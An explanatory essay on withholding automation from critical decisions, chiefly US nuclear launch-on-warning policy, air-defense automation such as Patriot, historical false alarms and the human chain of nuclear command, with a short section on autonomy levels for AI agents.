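# Keeping humans in critical decisions that machines could make: nuclear launch and other cases

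## What it means to withhold automation from a decision

In the United States, a computer may report a missile attack, but a person must order the response. Satellites and radars send their data to software that can raise an alarm within minutes. Engineers could connect that alarm directly to the launch system, but the government has kept the president between the two. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) records that the government restated this policy in May 2026, ahead of a review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, saying that a human stays "in the loop" in all cases.

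Withholding automation from a decision means deliberately leaving it to people when engineers could have built a machine to make it. A judge passing sentence in 1950 does not qualify, because no machine could have done the job. Nuclear launch is the gravest example. Others come from air defense, airliners that carry collision-avoidance computers, and reactors that shut themselves down but need an operator to restart them. In some of these fields, people later handed the decision to machines or kept only nominal control over it.

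In all the nuclear cases, people have little time to decide. An intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes. Satellites detect the heat of its engines soon after launch, but ground radars can confirm the attack only later, once the missile has climbed into their view. Anyone who wants to decide before the warheads land therefore has less than half an hour, and at first has only satellite data.

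### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers describe a person's role in an automated system relative to a "loop", the cycle in which the system senses, acts, and senses again. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person selects or authorizes the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can approve or stop the action in time. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) sorts existing weapons in much this way.

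Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working with the US Army's Patriot air defense missile, which has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator authorizes each engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it. Both modes use the same radar, computer and missile, but if the operator does nothing, the system fires only in automatic mode.

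Patriot has no switch for the third position, but a crew can end up there anyway. An automated system in the hands of a badly trained crew is, in Hawley's words, "a de facto fully automated system". The crew has a way to stop the shot and no good idea of when to use it. Lack of time can have the same effect. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that keep a human on the loop, and they concede that the operator may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement and able only to prevent the next one. For that first shot the human is out of the loop, whatever the manual calls the mode. (American policy does not forbid this for conventional weapons: the Pentagon's autonomy directive contains no requirement for a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out.)

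### What a system can do and what it may do alone

The loop terms describe a system's autonomy, meaning what it may do without a person, rather than its capability, meaning what it can do. A land mine is very simple, but once someone has armed it, no human is in or on the loop.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat the autonomy of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with software tools, as a design choice. They define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. A highly capable agent therefore has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can have high autonomy if its job is narrow, such as running calculations in the background all day.

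In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), all six of whom work at ExxonMobil, turn the distinction into a company procedure. Reviewers first grade what an agent is technically able to do on a five-level scale, and that grade limits how much it may be allowed to do. Within that limit, they decide how much to allow based on the possible harm, who is accountable for it, and whether anyone can undo the action. A control command to a chemical plant, for example, is harder to reverse than a coding agent's change to a file. If the risk is still too high at the lowest level, where a person starts every task, the company should not deploy the system as it stands. Zheng and colleagues compare the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a signature.

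What a machine can do and what it is permitted to do are not completely separate, since permission is useless if the machine cannot do the task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, describes one scale on which autonomy rises with capability, and it finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. Autonomy probably does tend to rise with capability, because the better a machine gets, the more people seem to lose by making it wait for approval. But people can still refuse to let a capable machine decide, and withholding automation means making that refusal.

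Two kinds of rule follow from the distinction. An autonomy limit restricts what a system may do without a person, however capable it is. A capability halt forbids building systems whose capabilities exceed a stated level. The American policy on nuclear launch is an autonomy limit and has never required anyone to stop improving the satellites.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a machine exceeds a limit on autonomy. *Loitering munitions* (2023), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, recounts a dispute over the Kargu-2, an attack drone. A UN report argued that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it to attack militias in March 2020 without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that the operator performs the missions in full. Before the UN report came out, the company had advertised the drone as having both autonomous and manual modes.

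### Sensing, assessing, deciding, executing

The decision to fire consists of several tasks. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides an automated system's work into four stages, which are acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In a missile attack, a satellite detects heat (sensing), a person or machine judges whether the heat means an attack and how large a one (assessing), the president chooses a reply (deciding), and crews launch the missiles (executing). Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

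Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects warships from missiles, can carry out a whole engagement by itself. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it searches, detects, evaluates, tracks, engages and checks whether it has destroyed the target. C-RAM, an American system that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, deliberately requires an operator's approval before it fires. Its radars find and follow the incoming round, and its software marks off zones around friendly aircraft where it must not shoot. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or a shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), judges that C-RAM could in theory complete the whole engagement safely and lawfully without the operator.

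The stage at which a person takes part in a decision matters a great deal. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Standing orders required the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to pass the attack report to headquarters. He thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and he reported a malfunction instead. He was right that there was no attack. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

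Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and others would decide how to respond. His decision point (a step in a procedure where a person can change what happens next) came before theirs. If the Soviet Union had automated his job and left the order to retaliate with its leaders, there would still have been a human in the loop for the launch, but that person would have had only minutes to act on a false report. Scharre cautions in his CNAS study that nobody knows how headquarters would have treated such a report. Even so, a promise to keep humans in the deciding stage does not specify who or what does the assessing.

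DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the loop vocabulary helped people discuss simple, linear systems but is no longer useful now that systems are more complex. That seems right about claims that a whole system "has a human in the loop", which can mean almost anything. But the terms are still useful if the speaker says which stage they apply to. Scharre and Horowitz similarly call it meaningless to describe a machine as autonomous without naming the task.

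### When something fails

A fail-safe design falls back to a harmless state when a part breaks or a connection is lost. The usual example is a reactor that drops its control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. A fail-deadly design responds to the failure by taking action. Scharre applies the two terms to uncrewed weapons that lose contact with their controllers. A fail-safe weapon then attacks only targets that a person approved beforehand, while a fail-deadly weapon may choose new ones.

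Fail-deadly design can be deliberate. A government that fears an enemy will kill its leaders first may want its missiles to launch if the leaders stop responding, so that the enemy gains nothing by killing them. Inaction can also be dangerous, as when two airliners are on a collision course.

Scharre argues that a person can also serve as the fail-safe, even if people make no fewer mistakes than machines, because they make different ones. A thousand copies of a program will all make the same error in the same situation, while a thousand operators almost certainly will not. Requiring a person to approve each shot also keeps one error from leading directly to the next. His evidence is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18 in two of the weapon's 11 engagements. Crews then regained control and stopped firing. With 60 batteries in the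 field and 41,000 coalition sorties, even a very low error rate could have destroyed many more aircraft. The argument is plausible, but it relies on a comparison with a fully autonomous Patriot that never existed, so the benefit of human control has not been measured.

Human approval can fail as a safeguard, as the Tornado shootdown showed. Patriot's software classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the electronic system that should have identified it as friendly did not work. By Scharre's account, the battery was in a semi-automatic mode that required human approval, and the operator accepted the classification and approved the shot. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. An Army investigation later criticized a culture of "trusting the system without question". If an army trains every crew to accept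 what the screen shows, the crews' mistakes are no longer independent of the software's, and the army loses the benefit of having a thousand different people make the decision.

### Four questions for each case

To find out whether people withheld automation from a decision, and whether the restraint lasted, one has to ask:

- Was fuller automation possible?
- Did anyone propose it?
- Who declined, and why?
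- Did the human point survive with real power to change the outcome?

Patriot is a good test case. Fuller automation was possible because the system had a built-in automatic mode, with logic the contractor had adapted from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Hawley recalls a school of thought in the Army, beginning in the late 1970s, that wanted automatic to be the preferred way of operating. Early studies he worked on supported the opposite view, because the software was brittle, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and Patriot would operate in crowded skies. When the Army fielded the weapon in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode.

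That restraint lasted until the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq's ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was pleased with the results and kept relying on it. After the second shoot-down in 2003, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defense, unless its own controllers approved. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017. They restored a human decision, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain that approval.

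Whether a person has real power over a decision is the hardest question to answer, because a person can make the decision without knowing it. Before the F-18 incident, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before any shot. The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, his order amounted to an order to fire.

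Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, examined 28 air defense systems and found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision. They name three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the system picks targets, including its known weaknesses, they must understand the situation around them, and they must be able to scrutinize the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it. The officer in the F-18 case did not meet the first condition, and the Patriot operator who approved the shot at the Tornado did not meet the third. All three take time, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a set of proposals to Congress, warns that an operator without at least a few seconds to think can end up approving the machine's choices without scrutiny.

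Records tend to show that somebody approved an action, but not whether that person could have refused. An unbroken run of approvals could equally mean that the machine was always right or that the operator had stopped checking. Refusals such as Petrov's are much better evidence, but they are rare.

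## Launch on warning in the United States and the refusal to make it automatic

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack and before the first warhead lands. A government that rejects it has to ride out the attack, which means absorbing the first strike and then deciding on retaliation. American officials argued about launch on warning from the late 1950s, and in October 1979 it entered the nuclear war plan as an option. Nothing in the declassified record suggests that the plan ever included automatic launch, in which missiles fire on a machine's judgment with no human decision after the alarm. Critics often treated the two as the same thing, with some reason, since a president who has a few minutes to say yes or no might not be deciding much.

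Burr (2001) published the first collection of government papers on the subject, *Launch on Warning*, for the National Security Archive, a private research institute in Washington. The National Security Archive (2019) later added papers from the Carter and Reagan years.

### Missiles that nobody can call back

In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, one of President Eisenhower's science advisers, told him that sensors able to detect Soviet missiles as they took off would give the United States time to fire its own before they were destroyed. A year later the Planning Board of the National Security Council considered the same idea and disliked it. The new Ballistic Missile Early Warning System radars would give about fifteen minutes' notice. Commanders can recall a bomber but not a missile, and the board found it "questionable" that American doctrine would allow anyone to launch such missiles solely on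 a system's warning. It wanted a reliable network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions on American soil. Burr reads this as tacit support for firing only after warheads had gone off.

Less than three months later, on October 5, 1960, one of the new radars, at Thule in Greenland, picked up what looked like dozens of incoming missiles. Borning writes in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) that the system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attack, put the certainty of a massive Soviet strike at 99.9 percent. NORAD went to its highest alert level, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The radar had detected the moon rising over Norway, and officers soon recognized the report as false. The people who specified the system had not considered the moon, so the 99.9 percent measured confidence only among the possibilities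 they had considered.

Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961, left a mixed record on launch on warning. In November 1961 he assured a senator that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess a warning, consult the president, send the order and launch all the bombers on alert and some of the missiles. The next year General Bernard Schriever, who ran weapons development for the Air Force, argued for a warning satellite called MIDAS, saying it would make launch on warning possible. A witness recalled that McNamara was furious and told Schriever the country would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant buying 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive an attack. The account comes from an interview given years later, so the wording may be off. But McNamara did rule against deploying MIDAS in August 1962, citing its cost, its overlap with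 other warning systems and the hardening of missile silos.

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the bombers and land-based missiles, took the opposite view. In 1968 its planners feared a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to prevent a launch while heavier Soviet missiles were on their way. They concluded that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" but that it was politically unacceptable, which the National Security Archive suggests was because the president would lose control. The planners hoped that better sensors and "streamlined" procedures for national leaders would eventually reduce the objection. They seem to have wanted a faster human decision, though a doctrine of firing on warning would have left the president less room to refuse.

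### An option that the Soviets could not rule out

The technical case for launch on warning improved after 1970, when satellites began to replace radars as the first source of warning. An adviser to Henry Kissinger had noted in 1969 that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false, whereas the new satellite might produce one false alarm a year. Even one a year is a lot if a missile launch depends on it. Harold Brown, a former Air Force secretary then serving as an arms control negotiator, told Kissinger in 1970 that the ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make a Soviet strike on American silos risky and unattractive, but he did not endorse it as a doctrine. Paul Nitze, another member of the negotiating team, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis but conceded that vulnerable missiles might force the United States into it.

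Brown's distinction between being able to launch on warning and promising to do so became the government's position. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, the arms control director, Fred Iklé, objected that launch on warning was prone to accidents. Kissinger answered that command arrangements could ensure that no missile was launched without "presidential authority". He and the Pentagon's leaders wanted to keep Moscow uncertain about what the United States would do. The Air Force later planned a demonstration in which crews would launch a Minuteman from California in response to data from a warning satellite, but the deputy secretary of defense cancelled it.

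Pentagon analysts gave launch on warning its most careful review in 1978 and judged that the United States could already do it. They agreed that it might deter an attack but considered it a poor way to save the missiles. The president and every possible successor would have to know the warning systems thoroughly and be ready to decide very quickly. The analysts wrote that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

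Brown, by then President Carter's secretary of defense, accepted launch on warning as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence. On October 1, 1979, war planners added a "launch under attack" option, limited to Minuteman missiles, to the nuclear war plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the term as a launch after warning and before first impact, though some writers reserve it for a launch after firmer confirmation. During the 1980s planners widened the option to include bombers and submarines.

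Two days after the plan took effect, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning to report a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) records that he wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left. A radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. In a memo that autumn, Odom asked for the new option to be withdrawn because the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the missile fields were under attack. He had two other objections, which would have held even with perfect sensors. The American missiles were aimed largely at silos that the Soviets would already have emptied, and the first American warheads to explode could destroy those arriving in a second wave. The memo probably went no further than his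 boss, Zbigniew Brzezinski.

President Reagan settled the policy in 1981 in National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13). The United States would not "rely on" launching in an "irrevocable manner" on warning, but it would leave Soviet planners highly uncertain about how it might respond. Bombers, which commanders could call back, had to be ready to take off on warning. General Ellis of SAC also argued for ambiguity, telling Congress that the option to launch on warning was useful because the enemy could not rule out its use.

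If the deterrent effect came from Soviet uncertainty, a human decision was enough to produce it, because Moscow had only to believe that an American president might fire in time. This probably weakened the case for automatic launch considerably, although the papers do not contain the argument in that form. Someone who thought a president would hesitate too long could still have argued for a machine. The science writer Nigel Calder expected such hesitation and thought a president would have good reason for it.

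### How close anyone came to proposing automatic launch

Schaefer (1981), in *Launch On Warning*, an article for the activist magazine *Science for the People*, said that the Defense Department had been considering launch on warning for over a decade and that it would leave the decision to launch "entirely to machines". But her next sentence said that in the version most often considered, the president or a stand-in would have a "yes-no" choice. Elsewhere she called that choice a veto, which would put the president on the loop instead of in it. The article doesn't make clear which she meant, but neither arrangement would leave the decision entirely to machines.

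Her own experts did not support the stronger claim either. Randall Forsberg, who directed an institute for disarmament studies, told her that a totally automated system would never be implemented and that she expected faster, more smoothly connected procedures instead. William Perry, an enthusiast for military electronics who had just left his post as the Pentagon's head of research, had said that launch on warning amounted to turning over the decision to start World War III. His remark shows that a senior official was horrified by the idea, but not that the Pentagon was planning it.

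Richard Garwin, a physicist and defense consultant, made the proposal that came closest to automatic launch. Around 1980 he suggested a system that the government would switch on if American submarines became vulnerable. If the system detected a mass attack, it would launch about 50 unarmed Minuteman missiles, which a coded command would arm in flight. He also discussed missiles that would be armed at launch, with or without a way to disarm them. Borning writes that the response would be "entirely predetermined" and that national leaders would only judge whether a massive attack was under way. Of the four stages of a decision, Garwin's plan kept people in the assessing stage and removed them from the deciding stage. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had complained of this kind of "preprogrammed President" in 1969.

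Garwin argued that his system would not raise the risk of accidental launch. A random signal would have to match a long code to trigger the missiles, and he calculated that even 1,000 such signals a minute would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but said it left out most of what could go wrong. He objected that the system would act on satellites alone, without waiting for radar, and that the Soviets might see 50 missiles coming and fire back without knowing they were unarmed. The second objection seems to me more serious, because no improvement in American equipment would remove it.

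So the published papers don't support the 1981 claim, since they contain no formal proposal, from the Pentagon or anyone else in government, to fire missiles with no human decision after the alarm. They don't completely rule one out, because many military files are still secret, censors blacked out most of one Carter-era critique of launch on warning, and the National Security Archive has been unable to find a study of command problems that Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote for Congress.

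### The test data of November 1979

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), a report by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater on their investigation of the warning system, describes how people dealt with an alarm. Satellites and radars served as independent checks on each other, and staff at four command posts compared the data. If something looked odd, duty officers held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, they held a threat assessment conference with more senior people. The third level was a missile attack conference with the president. In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in 1979 and the first half of 1980 reached the second level, and none had ever reached the third.

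On November 9, 1979, warning screens at NORAD in Colorado, SAC headquarters in Nebraska and the Pentagon falsely showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president on board. Missile crews went on a low-level alert, which by Schaefer's account meant taking the launch keys out of their strongboxes and putting them in the slots.

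Officers had doubts from the beginning. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that relations with Moscow were fairly calm and the radar stations reported no missiles. NORAD officers later told Hart that they had thought a false alarm very likely almost at once. They took eight minutes to conclude that there was no attack, according to the National Security Archive, though press accounts gave six.

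NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow got into the live display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, but National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Hartinger (1980), the general commanding NORAD, reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier requested a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the episode was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable.

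### The failed chip of June 1980

The next failure began with a six-second glitch on May 28, 1980, when a screen at SAC showed 2,020 missiles and one at the Pentagon's alternate command post in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody acted on it. Early on June 3, SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and the count soon jumped to 200. Within two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Harold Brown to Carter, reports that SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles after six minutes. After twelve, the Pentagon's screens showed 200, and then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed.

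The Pentagon's duty officer called a display conference and then raised it to a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Raising the conference level also led the Pacific Command, under the standing procedure, to ready its airborne command post. The aircraft took off from Hawaii after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed up for several hours.

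Hart and Goldwater say officers at every command post disbelieved the screens within minutes because no satellite or radar had detected anything, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts saw different numbers. According to Brown's memo, the conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display and SAC stood down a minute later. Borning says the alert lasted three minutes and 12 seconds, but NORAD's chronology, the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, fits Brown's figure much better.

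NORAD kept the computers in the same configuration to see if the error would come back. On June 6 it did, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time the alert lasted 17 minutes. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a machine that prepared messages for the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. The machine did not use standard methods for catching transmission errors, and NORAD had no display of what the machine was sending.

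NORAD then changed the format of the test messages, added error checks and a display of outgoing messages, and built a test center away from the live system. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with direct reports from the sensors before alerting the bombers. Until then, he was supposed to alert them on any indication of attack. Although he was a human in the loop, he was expected to react almost automatically, which was tolerable because starting the bombers' engines did not commit anyone to further action.

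Brown told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers, but that there was "no chance", as Time quoted him, of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. Hart and Goldwater likewise concluded that the country depended on computers but was not controlled by them. They also recommended keeping the people who judge whether an attack is happening separate from the people who respond to it.

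I doubt these alarms show that an automatic launch system would have started a war. In 1979 and 1980 the satellites and radars detected no attack, so a machine that took its data straight from the sensors and required both kinds to agree would not have launched either. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas had made this argument in an earlier study, calling the chance of two different systems raising matching false alarms at once "infinitesimal". The moonrise is better evidence against automation, because the sensor itself produced the false alarm and the computer rated an attack as nearly certain. In June 1980, officers contributed by recognizing that the numbers made no sense, though no one had told them in advance how a faulty chip would affect the display.

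How well they would have done in a crisis is uncertain. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that commanders might have launched bombers or worse if the alarms had come during Soviet missile tests or a period of high tension. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" even after officers knew that the June data were wrong, and they asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of bad data.

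### A lawsuit against delegating war to a computer

Clifford Johnson, a private citizen, asked the federal courts to declare launch on warning unconstitutional. A district court dismissed his case in 1984, and three appeals judges heard his lawyer, Claudia Brisson, in San Francisco in July 1985. In the Ninth Circuit transcript, *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), Brisson argued that firing on a warning in peacetime would start a war without Congress, which alone can declare one, and would give the president's power as commander in chief to a computer. She agreed that a vote in Congress could fix the first problem but not the second.

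One judge stated the theory more starkly than she had, saying the decision was "turned over to a computer" with no human being involved. The government's lawyer, John Penrose, neither confirmed nor denied that such a system existed. He said the question was whether courts should rule on launch on warning at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision". He argued that the Constitution leaves military affairs to Congress and the president. The judges pressed both sides. One doubted that launching nuclear missiles could count as limited military action. Another asked whether a president in 1940 would have had to convene Congress before sending fighters against approaching bombers.

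The hearing shows how hard it is to test a secret procedure in court. The government had never answered the complaint, and Brisson said her client would rely on public knowledge instead of calling officers to testify about their orders, so the judges argued about a machine that nobody had shown to exist. In 1987, Borning described a suit by Johnson as still in progress. By then, the claim about delegation was closer to what the evidence could support. It was that launch on warning left a president too little time and so passed his powers to subordinates.

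### Missile defense and the same problem

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, raised the question of automation again, this time for weapons that destroy missiles instead of cities. Some of the planned interceptors would have operated from space and hit Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning, a period of only a few minutes. Critics asked how anyone could approve the shot in time. Borning also worried that the software would be the most complex ever built and that nobody could test all of it under battle conditions without fighting a nuclear war.

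Opponents of automatic launch did not necessarily object to automatic interception. When a judge asked Brisson whether Johnson's rule would cover interceptors, she said it applied only to retaliatory missiles. The distinction makes sense because an interceptor fired by mistake would probably kill nobody, though the Soviets might still have misread the launch.

Congress was stricter. In the defense authorization act of December 1987, it barred federal agencies from supporting command systems that would let such defenses fire on missiles in the early phases of flight "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority." The rule limited autonomy directly and left the government free to build better interceptors. But its wording is loose. An "appropriate level" need not be the president, and a commander who switches the system on for the duration of a crisis could claim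 to have made the decision. The rule was never tested, because the United States never deployed the space weapons of the 1980s.

### The four questions

Fuller automation of a nuclear launch was technically possible from about the early 1970s. Satellites could report a mass launch, computers could process the data, and the Air Force had told Kennedy in 1962 that twenty Minuteman missiles on normal alert could launch within thirty seconds. Nobody knows how reliable the combination would have been, since the government cancelled even the one-missile demonstration. Garwin proposed partial automation, with people still in charge of recognizing the attack.

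Many people rejected automatic launch, but usually by rejecting launch on warning as a doctrine, since automatic launch was too remote to need a separate refusal. The Planning Board and Nitze feared false alarms. Kissinger was willing to fire on warning but insisted on presidential authority. The strongest argument yet for automatic launch came from a 1981 Pentagon study. It found that in an attack led by submarines, commanders might have three and a half minutes before they lost their communications, and that no available procedure could get an order out in that time. The Reagan administration responded by paying for better command and communications systems.

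The duty officers at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon clearly had real power to reject a warning, because they saw screens full of missiles and decided that the missiles were not there. The president's power to do so is untested, since no alarm got as far as a missile attack conference. Blair testified in the 1980s that American forces were in practice "geared for launch on warning" regardless of declared policy, and he believed that the new option had weakened an older safeguard, which was to wait for confirmation that an attack was real. In his view, a president would still have had to give the order, but with less evidence and under more pressure to say yes.

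## The people between a president's order and a nuclear launch

After a president decides to use nuclear weapons, other people have to check the order, encode it, send it and turn the keys. A computer could do most of this. The people are there largely to prevent a launch without the president's approval, and they have much less power to stop one that the president wants.

Only the president can order a nuclear strike, a power known as sole authority. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, writes that the president needs nobody's agreement and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), traces the power to August 1945, when it began as a restraint. The secretary of war and the Army chief of staff had approved the order to bomb Hiroshima, and the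 general in charge was to continue bombing unless told otherwise. That default changed the day after the Nagasaki bombing, when the chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote that the third bomb was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President."

The National Security Council made the rule formal in 1948, the year President Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. The bombs had no locks, so he left them with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. According to the FAS Public Interest Report's *How One Decision Maker Triggered the End of the World* (1975), the commission's custodians worked on aircraft carriers and bomber bases and released a weapon only on proof of the president's authorization. The government relaxed civilian custody "with surprising speed" as the Soviet threat grew, according to *The Evolution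 of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a formerly secret history written for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975).

### From the order to the keys

A launch can begin with officers waking the president to report an attack, or with the president calling them. The steps are nearly the same in both cases, but the time available differs. Under attack, the president may have less than ten minutes to decide, while an unprompted order would leave officers time to ask questions.

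A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase, the "football", that holds secure communications equipment and a book of prepared strikes. Jimmy Carter found the book too complicated for a quick decision, and a later aide compared the simplified version to a Denny's breakfast menu. Most presidents were horrified by the plans, according to *A Sobering Duty*, a study by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The decision legally belongs to the president alone, who may pick an option, ask for a new one if time allows, or do nothing.

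The president then reads a code from a plastic card, called the "biscuit", to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Officers there check the code to confirm who is calling, which is clerical work and doesn't involve judging whether the order is lawful or sane. But these officers also know what is happening in the world and could delay the order. The only other person in that position is the head of Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which now runs the nuclear forces.

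General Robert Kehler, who led STRATCOM from 2011 to 2013, told Knight-Boyle that if nothing seemed to justify the order, whoever received it should ask for more information, and should refuse if the order was illegal. He could not imagine them simply answering "You got it, boss," though he conceded it was theoretically possible. PBS's *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused* (2017) reported that he had told the Senate much the same. *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order* (Insinna, 2017) reported a milder answer from General John Hyten, who led STRATCOM at the time and said he would respond to an illegal order by offering the president alternatives. The Congressional Research Service also expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

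These officers have some influence, mostly in peacetime. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, was not very worried about a president who "went crazy" one day, but he told Knight-Boyle that there is little protection against one who is "erratic in a war". War gives a president more room to argue that a strike is lawful. Military lawyers have already reviewed the prepared strikes, so an officer who objected to one would probably have to argue about the circumstances instead of the targets.

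If nobody holds up the order, the command center turns it into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters. The message contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that prove it is genuine, and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. The staff, whose only role is to carry out the order, can send the message within a minute.

Launch crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message. If the codes match, the order is genuine, and the procedure requires no further judgment. The crews work under the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to carry out a critical step alone. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer fetch the firing key from a safe, and a launch takes four people in all. On land, each crew has two officers, who must turn their keys at the same moment to cast one vote for launch. Five crews share a squadron of 50 missiles,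 and two votes are enough to launch them.

The missiles would therefore launch, in Knight-Boyle's words, "even if six launch officers refused". Four officers could block the launch only if each belonged to a different crew, since a crew cannot vote to launch with only one key. They would have almost no time to find each other, because the missiles can launch two minutes after the order arrives. The crew of an E-6B command aircraft can also launch the missiles if the underground control centers are disabled.

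The crews are in the loop in the strict sense that nothing launches until somebody turns a key, but they take part only in executing the order. They work deep underground and know almost nothing about why it came. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, told the Senate in 2017 that the military presumes orders from its chain of command to be legal.

### Always and never

Feaver calls the basic design problem the "always/never dilemma", a phrase that The President and the Bomb's *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017) takes from the same testimony. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, or they will deter nobody, and they must never work without that order. These aims conflict because a lock that stops a rogue colonel from launching a weapon will also stop a loyal one whose superiors have been killed and whose radio has gone silent.

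The main device on the "never" side is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, dates these locks to the 1960s. The unlocking codes arrive with the order, so a crew that wants to start a war by itself doesn't have them. The two-person rule uses keys and safes to keep one person from acting alone, and under the voting rule even two conspirators are one vote short.

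The protection was patchy for a long time. Submarine crews that had lost contact with their commanders kept the physical means to launch until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded devices to their missiles. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, told Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) that he had worked out how to fire 200 missiles without authorization. (The figure is 150 later in the same article, which wisely leaves out the method.)

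"Never" has meant never without the president's order, and no lock prevents a launch that the president orders. Dumbacher notes that past reforms aimed to prevent accidents and unauthorized launches, while today's proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike.

### Authority given in advance

For much of the Cold War, the "always" side had a weak point in Washington, where one bomb could kill everyone able to give the order. Presidents responded with predelegation, meaning that they gave subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. (The Soviet Union later built Perimeter for the same problem.)

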